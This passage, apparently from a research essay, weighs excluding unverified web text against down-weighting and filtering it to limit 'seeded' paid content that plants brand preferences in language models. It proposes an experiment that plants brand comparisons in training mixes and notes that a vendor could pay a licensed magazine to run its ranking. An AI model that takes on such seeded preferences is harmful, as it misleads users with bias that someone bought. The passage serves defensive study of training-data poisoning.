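Excluding text that cannot be verified leaves very little to train on unless the remaining text is repeated. With repetition, exclusion removes 89% of the seeded text but loses 29% of the data's value. Down-weighting loses almost none of that value but removes less than a quarter of the seeded text. Down-weighting combined with the filter removes 82% with nearly the same small loss, so on these figures a developer would do better to keep the web text and filter it. However, if the filter caught only 30% of seeded pages, about 3 billion seeded tokens would remain, and exclusion would look more attractive.

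The balance also depends on scale. In a run of 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3's, 460 billion verified tokens would be worth at most 7.3 trillion, a fifth of the total, however often the developer repeated them. Repeating verified text is a practical substitute for unverified text when training small and medium-sized models, but not frontier models, unless the verified collection grows a great deal.

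Experiments broadly support the formula, though not for every kind of text. The Comma team trained a second model on 2 trillion tokens by going through its mix twice, which repeated some sources up to 16 times. The second model scored 57.4 on average, compared with 54.7 for the first. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that small German models did better after 3.6 passes over carefully filtered text than after one pass over more varied text. But *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that replacing fresh text with repeats does more harm for Wikipedia, code and medical text than for some other kinds. Verified collections contain a lot of these three kinds, so the formula may overstate the value of repeating their text.

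Repeating verified text also cannot supply what the collection lacks. Training on patents 13 times won't teach a model what people do on a camping trip. Repetition also multiplies any seeded text that gets into the verified part. If the purifier's maker pays a licensed magazine to run its ranking, the model trains on that article about 13 times, and the placement becomes worth that much more to the maker.

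### Finding out how much web text a model needs

The most useful experiment would measure how quickly the performance gap on everyday tasks closes as a developer adds unverified text to a verified corpus. Researchers could replace 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the Common Pile's training mix with text from FineWeb, then train the same small model on each version. If 10% web text closed most of the 8-point gap on HellaSwag, a developer would need little enough of it to make very strict filtering, or even some human checking, practical. If the gap closed only in proportion to the web text added, closing most of it would take too much web text to check this carefully.

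This would take little computing. Each run would need about 70% as much as Graf and colleagues' largest model, or a little over six hours on the same four nodes. Five mixes with three runs each would take about four days.

The standard tests would not be enough, so the researchers should add questions about ordinary products and local services, and repeat the work in at least one language with few formal publishers. They should also plant the same brand comparisons in the web text of every mix, to see whether a mostly verified corpus weakens a seeded preference or just contains less of the seeded text. To imitate a frontier run, they could shrink the verified part to about 2 billion tokens, so that even a small model would have to train on it 13 times.

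Nobody has measured how much of the verified text is itself paid for, either. The table assumes that licensed sources contain a tenth as much seeded text as the open web. Test purchases from publishers that license their archives would give a first estimate of the real figure. If it were closer to half, a verified-only corpus would still contain about 3 billion seeded tokens in the example, and the developer would have given up the forums, the small sites and most of the world's languages for a reduction of less than 50%.
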